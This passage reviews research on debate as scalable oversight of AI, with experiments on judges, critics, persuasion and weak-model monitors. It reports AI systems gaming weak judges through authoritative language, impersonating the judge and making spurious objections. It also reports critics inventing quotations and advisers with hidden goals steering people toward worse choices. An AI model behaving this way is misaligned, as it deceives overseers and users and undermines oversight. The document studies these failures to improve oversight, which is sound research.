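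The hidden text probably explains much of the success, though. A debater who has the story can quote the passage that answers the question, and a judge who hasn't read the story starts out knowing very little. In the toy model, hiding the text makes *e* large. But in many real tasks, the judge can see everything relevant and still can't tell whether the answer is right. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried debate without hidden information in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), it did not consistently beat simply asking the judge to answer.

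A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026), suggests a reason. In its experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This condition often fails in current experiments, but it should hold in the feared situation, where the policy is more capable than its judge and could also act as the critic. Debate might therefore become more useful as the policy's lead over the judge grows, provided the judge can still follow the argument.

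### Debates about contested facts

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and could cite scientific sources. Each judge gave an answer, questioned either the consultant or the two debaters over three rounds, and then answered again.

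Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultancy results are more interesting when split by who was right to begin with.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

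A correct consultant won over about 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while an incorrect one won over about 51% of those who had started out right. Argument therefore favoured the truth by a fair margin, even without an opponent. Judges' accuracy still fell slightly because more of them had started out right than wrong. Across all sessions, judges accepted 84% of the consultant's correct positions and 63% of its incorrect ones. A policy rewarded by such judges would be rewarded more often for correct positions, but it would still be rewarded for most of its incorrect ones.

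Debate helped largely by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges were only 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The claims also suited debate well, because published evidence had settled them and the debaters could cite it.

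Carro and colleagues instead had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology without privileged access to the answers. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Before and after reading a debate, the judges said which of two statements was true. The table also includes AI judges, which the researchers tested without giving them any beliefs beforehand.

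| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The improvement among people may be overstated, because they happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and unsure people who choose again tend to move back towards 50%. People who faced a consultant ended at 48.8%, but with fewer than a hundred judges in each group, the nine-point difference between debate and consultancy isn't conclusive.

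Gemma, the small judge, did better than chance without the debate but no better than chance after reading two well-written opposing cases. Debate can therefore lead a judge that can't evaluate the arguments to abandon correct answers it would have given on its own.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, with lone judges giving up the right answer 18.7% of the time and switching to it 25.8% of the time. The differences were clearer with seven judges than with three. Models that share blind spots may find the same mistakes convincing, in which case adding more copies of a judge will not help a panel detect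 a flawed argument.

### Training a policy and its critic together

None of these debaters were trained on the judge's verdicts. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them, so if it had committed to its own answer before judging, it would have rejected many correct answers.

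In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate, the policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, for example, the solution earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25. Rewards from both roles trained the same model, and neither the policy nor the judge saw the answer key.

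The researchers tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

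The judge in the earlier example has an MCC of 0.66. If it accepts 20 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 10, its MCC falls to 0.45, even though its pass rate rises.

Without a critic, training went roughly as the argument from judges' errors predicts. The reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert remarks that impersonated the judge. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The impersonation was crude enough for any human reader to notice, but the judge didn't catch it. This counts against Paul Christiano's hope that overseers will stop clumsy attempts before training reaches skilful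 ones, at least when nobody reads the answers.

The judge's MCC held steady for much longer with the critic, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop there, so this stability matters more than a slightly higher peak.

The peak did rise, from 72.63% without the critic to 74.74% with it. Training on the true answers reached 77.30%, which serves as a practical ceiling. The share of the gap that debate closed was therefore

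(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The 45% sounds more impressive than the two percentage points it represents, and it is less certain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its estimated range, the same two points would be 66% of the gap.

Debate also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, so some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and the critic clearly changed what the policy learned, since the impersonation and similar tricks did not appear.

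Other remedies did worse than the baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster exploitation, even though comparing a correct solution with a wrong one might have exposed the error. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that side-by-side comparison makes judges easier to distract.

More surprisingly, after training on a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. The result supports Chenyu Zhou's finding that convincing errors spread to new questions, and suggests that even a small number of exploitable tasks could do harm on other tasks.

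### The taste for length returns

The debate results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. The critic was exploiting the judge's preference for longer text, which probably also lowered many judges' scores on LLMBar. In debate, the intended remedy, this bias led the judge to reject good answers instead of accepting bad ones.

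Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the critic from exploiting the judge's length bias, but they also left it less room to explain a subtle error. The limits worked because the researchers could see the bias and easily measure length. A bias towards, say, a certain kind of reasoning would be harder to notice and to limit. Kenton and colleagues expect the players in debate training to end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them.

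Even with the limit, the critic did not review solutions honestly. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded more for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It identified real gaps in some critiques and quibbled over the wording of the problem in others.

When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic behaved worse. It invented quotations, falsely accused the policy of misreading the problem and put its claims in bold or capital letters. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and without any critic, the policy exploited it faster than it had exploited the standard judge.

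When the policy could reply to the critic, accuracy with the weakened judge rose considerably, almost to the level the standard judge had supported with a critique alone. The rebuttals, like the critiques, were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematical details. This is roughly what the toy model predicts when the two sides are equally matched, because their rhetoric cancels out and leaves the parts of the argument that can be checked.

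Two further experiments suggest different answers. In one, the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about its usual level. The researchers think that solving the problem was the easier way to win, which suggests that the truth does have an advantage. However, an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, and a habit acquired in earlier training might be harder to override.

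In the other experiment, the researchers trained critics with the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from. Either way, a critic that can identify the right answer isn't enough if the judge responds poorly to true arguments.

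Wells and colleagues had less success in 2026 with a similar design, which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Wells and colleagues used easier problems and limited the policy's reasoning to leave it room to improve. But debate evidently doesn't always protect a judge, and nobody has yet shown that the benefits Kenton and colleagues found extend to tasks without a checkable answer.

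### When one advocate is better than the other

Equal skill is a strong assumption. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured what happens when skill is unequal. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 judge set-ups then decided between arguments by two different models.

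Each advocate was equally likely to represent either side, so if only the merits mattered, each would win about half the time. If two advocates win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of their *n* contests, the judge's *persuadability* for that pair is

*p* = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*.

The measure is 0 when the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. When the skill gap was widest, usually with GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91%. The large proprietary models were generally among the steadier judges, but even with them the stronger advocate won up to 79% of these contests.

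These cases have no agreed right answer, so the results measure how much advocacy sways a judge, not how often it misleads one. A good judge should be swayed by a better legal argument. Content mattered somewhat, since giving an advocate the arguments from the real case raised its success in all eight comparisons, though usually only slightly. But the AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, and neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

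A judge can also seem hard to persuade because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. This was the main reason that GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning seemed the hardest judge to sway. Reversing the order of the parties changed 58% of its verdicts, slightly more than if it had decided by coin toss. When it was given an argument from only one side, its verdict changed 82% of the time.

One-sided pressure also affected some of the better judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its view in 11% of cases after reading an opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Adding an opponent removes this problem because the judge no longer has a single user to agree with.

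Kenton and colleagues' design keeps *d* small by having one model play both roles. Their preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without a critic, and a developer who saved money by using an older model as the critic would bring the difference back. Access to evidence also matters. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a small preliminary test in which AI judges could generally spot manipulative arguments about factual questions when they had the source material, but not without it.

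### Persuading people

AI models can also out-argue people who are skilled at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues had members of the public rate their agreement with a policy position, discuss it by text with a model or a person who argued for it, and rate it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral conversation. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The debaters did not catch up even when they were offered £1,000 prizes or practised against the AI.

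The models' advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%.

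People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not vary accuracy while holding everything else constant. Still, volume seems to have mattered more than accuracy, as in the critic's success with long critiques.

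A model can be persuasive without being less accurate. Some of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models that argued against conspiracy theories were just as effective when the researchers required them to be truthful. But models told to mislead people were, on average, as good at promoting conspiracy theories as other models were at debunking them. Rewarding persuasion alone would therefore do little to keep a model accurate. Kenton and colleagues' baseline shows this directly, since its reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall.

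Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting a wrong answer past a check. Whether a government should adopt a policy is partly a matter of values, so someone who moves a few points towards agreement has not necessarily made a mistake. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had no answer to verify and heard only one side, as in consultancy. The study's results can't be converted into a false-positive rate, and they may overstate how often the same models could fool someone whose job was to look for errors.

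The effects on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for politics but less so for oversight, where developers can act on an approval by rewarding the model being trained or releasing a product long before the overseer reconsiders.

Hearing the other side can also protect people from being misled. In the conspiracy study, participants who read a correction straight after the misleading conversation typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, the misleading model had no chance to reply, so this was not an equal contest.

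*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a more practical arrangement. Its 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with advice from Gemini 3 Flash. In some conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a worse fund with a high fee. The adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time. When the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash watched the conversation and privately warned the participant about possible manipulation, the success rate fell to 30.4%.

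The weaker model only had to notice that the adviser was pushing a choice the available information didn't support; it didn't have to out-argue the adviser. This is encouraging for oversight by weaker models, but the participants had much of the relevant evidence, including the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds. On tasks where neither the person nor the weaker model can check the adviser's claims, the weaker model would have less evidence on which to base a warning.

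The warnings also made people distrust good advice. With honest advisers, the share of participants who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. If trusting a misleading adviser and distrusting an honest one are equally harmful, a warning system with these error rates does more good than harm only when more than about one adviser in five is trying to mislead. Some of the wrong decisions about honest advisers were less harmful than this comparison assumes, since participants who refused an honest request for access to their files often offered to share a narrower selection instead.
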